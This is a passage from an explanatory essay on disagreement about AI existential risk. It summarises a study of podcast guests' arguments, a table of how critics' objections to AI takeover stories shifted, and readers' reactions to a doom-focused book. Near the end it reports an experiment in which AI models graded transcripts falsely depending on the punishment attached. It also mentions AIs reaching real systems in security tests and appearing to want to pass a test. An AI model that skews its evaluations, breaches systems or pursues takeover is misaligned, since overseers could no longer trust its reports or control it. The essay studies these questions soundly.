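Some evidence of this kind has emerged since then, including cases in 2026 where AIs reached real systems during security tests. The estimates date from 2023, so they can't show how the sceptics reacted to it.

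It isn't unusual for opponents to finish a project like this still disagreeing. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify as either. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but often gained a more detailed view of the problem.

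### What podcast guests disagree about

The institute needed its participants to cooperate for two months. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead used arguments people had already made on the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast.

They had AI language models summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and break it into conclusions and supporting claims. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models labelled every claim as a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value judgement or a definition. They also added unstated claims that a guest's argument needed.

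On existential risk, the models compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. The models then looked for the claims on which each pair disagreed. They called a disagreement a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled all their others.

| Type of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
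|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causes and forecasts. Guests talked about facts more than anything else, but disagreed about them only half as often as that would suggest. The remaining disagreements were over definitions.

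One comparison pairs Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which were root disagreements. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and Yampolskiy doesn't. LeCun also thinks that good AIs could stop rogue ones and that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy answers that an existential disaster allows no second chance. Neither wants humanity to die out, so their dispute has little to do with values.

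These results fit the "magic step" objection, which is usually a complaint about a missing cause. But the category of causal claims is much wider, and includes both the claim that training gives AIs strange goals and the claim that nanobots could kill everyone. When Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments by mechanism, the most common one among pessimists was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Ten optimists said there was no believable route to superintelligence in the near future. Others argued that a human-designed AI won't have the drives that evolution gave animals. The main arguments were about whether such an AI will exist and what goals it will have, more than about the weapon it would use.

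The method has several limits. All the guests appeared on one podcast, whose host chose the guests and questions. Most of the guests weren't answering each other, and their interviews could be years apart, so a guest in 2018 and a guest in 2026 who disagree about what AI can do may both have been right at the time.

The labels also depend on how well the models classified the disagreements. The models classed the clash over countermeasures as a disagreement about facts, although LeCun and Yampolskiy were arguing about whether a past pattern will continue. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. This supports the extraction, but it didn't test whether the models correctly identified where two arguments clashed. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad finding, which matches what the institute's participants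 said about their own disagreements.

### Where the objections went next

Each response to the "magic step" objection removed something that critics had disliked. This table shows what the critics turned to afterwards.

| Response | What it removed | What critics attacked next |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's defenders treat nanotechnology as only an example | The need for one particular invention | Whether anything could count against the claim |
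| Karnofsky and the Stuxnet essay use ordinary means | Exotic technology | Whether AI could run power stations and chip factories without people |
| Sable takes control before it has nanotechnology | Nanotechnology as the way to win | Careless companies and governments (Kraus), one AI's sudden lead (Collier), and whether a superintelligence would need goals of its own (The Argument) |
| *AI 2027* relies on robots, office politics and germs | Nanobots and irresistible persuasion | The speed of progress, weak defences against germs (Buterin), and AIs that trust each other (Gatlen) |
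| *Gradual Disempowerment* has no plot by AIs | Scheming and a sudden attack | Why powerful people would give up control (Davidson), and why opposition would fail (Jedlička) |
| Carlsmith puts probabilities on broad steps | Any particular method of takeover | Whether multiplying makes the answer too small (Yudkowsky), and whether such numbers are reliable (Narayanan and Kapoor) |

The early critics mostly attacked the stories' chemistry and engineering. Later critics more often attacked assumptions about what AIs will want, whether they will cooperate, and how companies, governments and voters will respond. Some of this shift was probably unavoidable, because a story that no longer needs a miraculous invention usually needs people to make more mistakes or to keep making them for longer.

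But the table can't show that any critic changed position, because the critics in each row are usually different people. Noah Smith complained in 2023 that there was no plausible mechanism, and Clara Collier objected in 2025 to Sable's sudden lead. Her review doesn't show what he would think of Sable. Other critics, such as Scott Aaronson, had the later objection all along.

Published objections can misrepresent why readers reject a story, even if the readers stay the same. Suppose 100 people reject a story about nanobots. For 40 of them, the nanobots are the only problem. The other 60 doubt that an AI would want to kill anyone, but 30 of them complain about the nanobots instead, because nanobots are easier to make fun of. The writer therefore hears 70 complaints about nanobots and 30 about motives.

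Now the writer replaces the nanobots with hacking. The 40 people who only minded the nanobots are satisfied and say nothing, while the other 60 all complain about motives. Forty people have stopped resisting and nobody has invented a new objection, but the critics seem to have changed their demands because complaints about motives have doubled.

Some people do switch, as Alice did from the boilers to the sandbar, and sceptics can do it too. If someone has said for years that they aren't worried because nanobots are impossible, a good story without nanobots should make them at least a little more worried. If their estimate doesn't change at all, nanobots probably weren't their real reason.

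### What readers said had changed their minds

A few readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* wrote down what they believed before and after reading it, which shows individual changes better than a list of complaints does. dvd (2025), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, had a background in social science and national security. Before reading the book, dvd had considered existential risk from AI exotic and far-fetched, and suspected AI executives of using it for hype.

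After reading the book, dvd was "really just not sure", partly because Yudkowsky and Soares seemed sincere and were proposing something that would cost AI companies money. dvd was also persuaded that nobody knows how close AI is to superintelligence, so a company might create it by being reckless.

dvd's remaining objections were mostly about the AI's motives. Why would it care about its own survival, or treat all its copies as one self? Why would its goals be limitless? dvd was far more intelligent than the mosquitoes in the back yard and would happily have killed them, but didn't spray because the spray would also kill butterflies and fireflies. An AI with several goals might face similar trade-offs. dvd also asked why there would be no period in which an AI was strong enough to attack but weak enough to lose.

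dvd didn't complain about Sable's plague, and even suggested another way for an AI to kill everyone, by faking a missile attack on radar screens and starting a nuclear war. For this reader, the weapon wasn't the problem.

Another reader, from Spain, wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* after seeing dvd's review. This reader took the risk more seriously than before but finished the book "not persuaded". The case seemed to depend on too many unlikely conditions, namely that nobody can test the AI safely, undo a mistake or see what the AI is thinking, and that the catastrophe comes suddenly. The reader also doubted the authors' authority because they don't build or test current AI systems. Since experts disagreed so strongly, the reader settled on a more cautious estimate of about one in five.

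The worried experts in the institute's project also ended up at one in five. So someone who is "not persuaded" may reject near-certain doom but still think the danger is enormous. When pressed in the comments, dvd didn't want to give a precise probability, but agreed that there was at least a 10% chance of something that would kill more than half of humanity or make it suffer severely. dvd would also have paused AI at once if that had no side effects. In both cases, the reader's resistance fell, and the remaining objections were mostly about other steps.

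Two volunteers can't represent the public, especially since both already knew the online community around Yudkowsky. But their reports show that a person can become much more worried and still write a critical review.

Another reviewer of the book, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, later became more receptive for a different reason. The reviewer had originally argued that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want anything. Without that step, the reviewer thought, the rest of the argument fails, because an AI that wants nothing has no reason to resist being switched off. The story about Sable couldn't fill this gap, since a fictional AI wants whatever its authors decide.

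When the reviewer reposted the piece, a new introduction described an experiment in which Anthropic asked its models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative verdict would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave positive verdicts about 74% of the time. When Anthropic told them instead that a positive verdict would lead to punishment, they gave positive verdicts to the same transcripts 3% of the time.

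The reviewer concluded that these models were choosing answers partly by their expected consequences, called this "not yet a goal" but a gesture toward one, and became more open to the book's claim. The sceptics in the institute's project had said they would respond the same way, since they too gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory.

The experiment supports only part of the book's argument. A model that changes its verdict to spare someone punishment might have learned a kind of mercy from human writing, which is very different from wanting to survive or gain power. One commenter thought a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was clearer evidence because the AIs seemed to want to pass a test.
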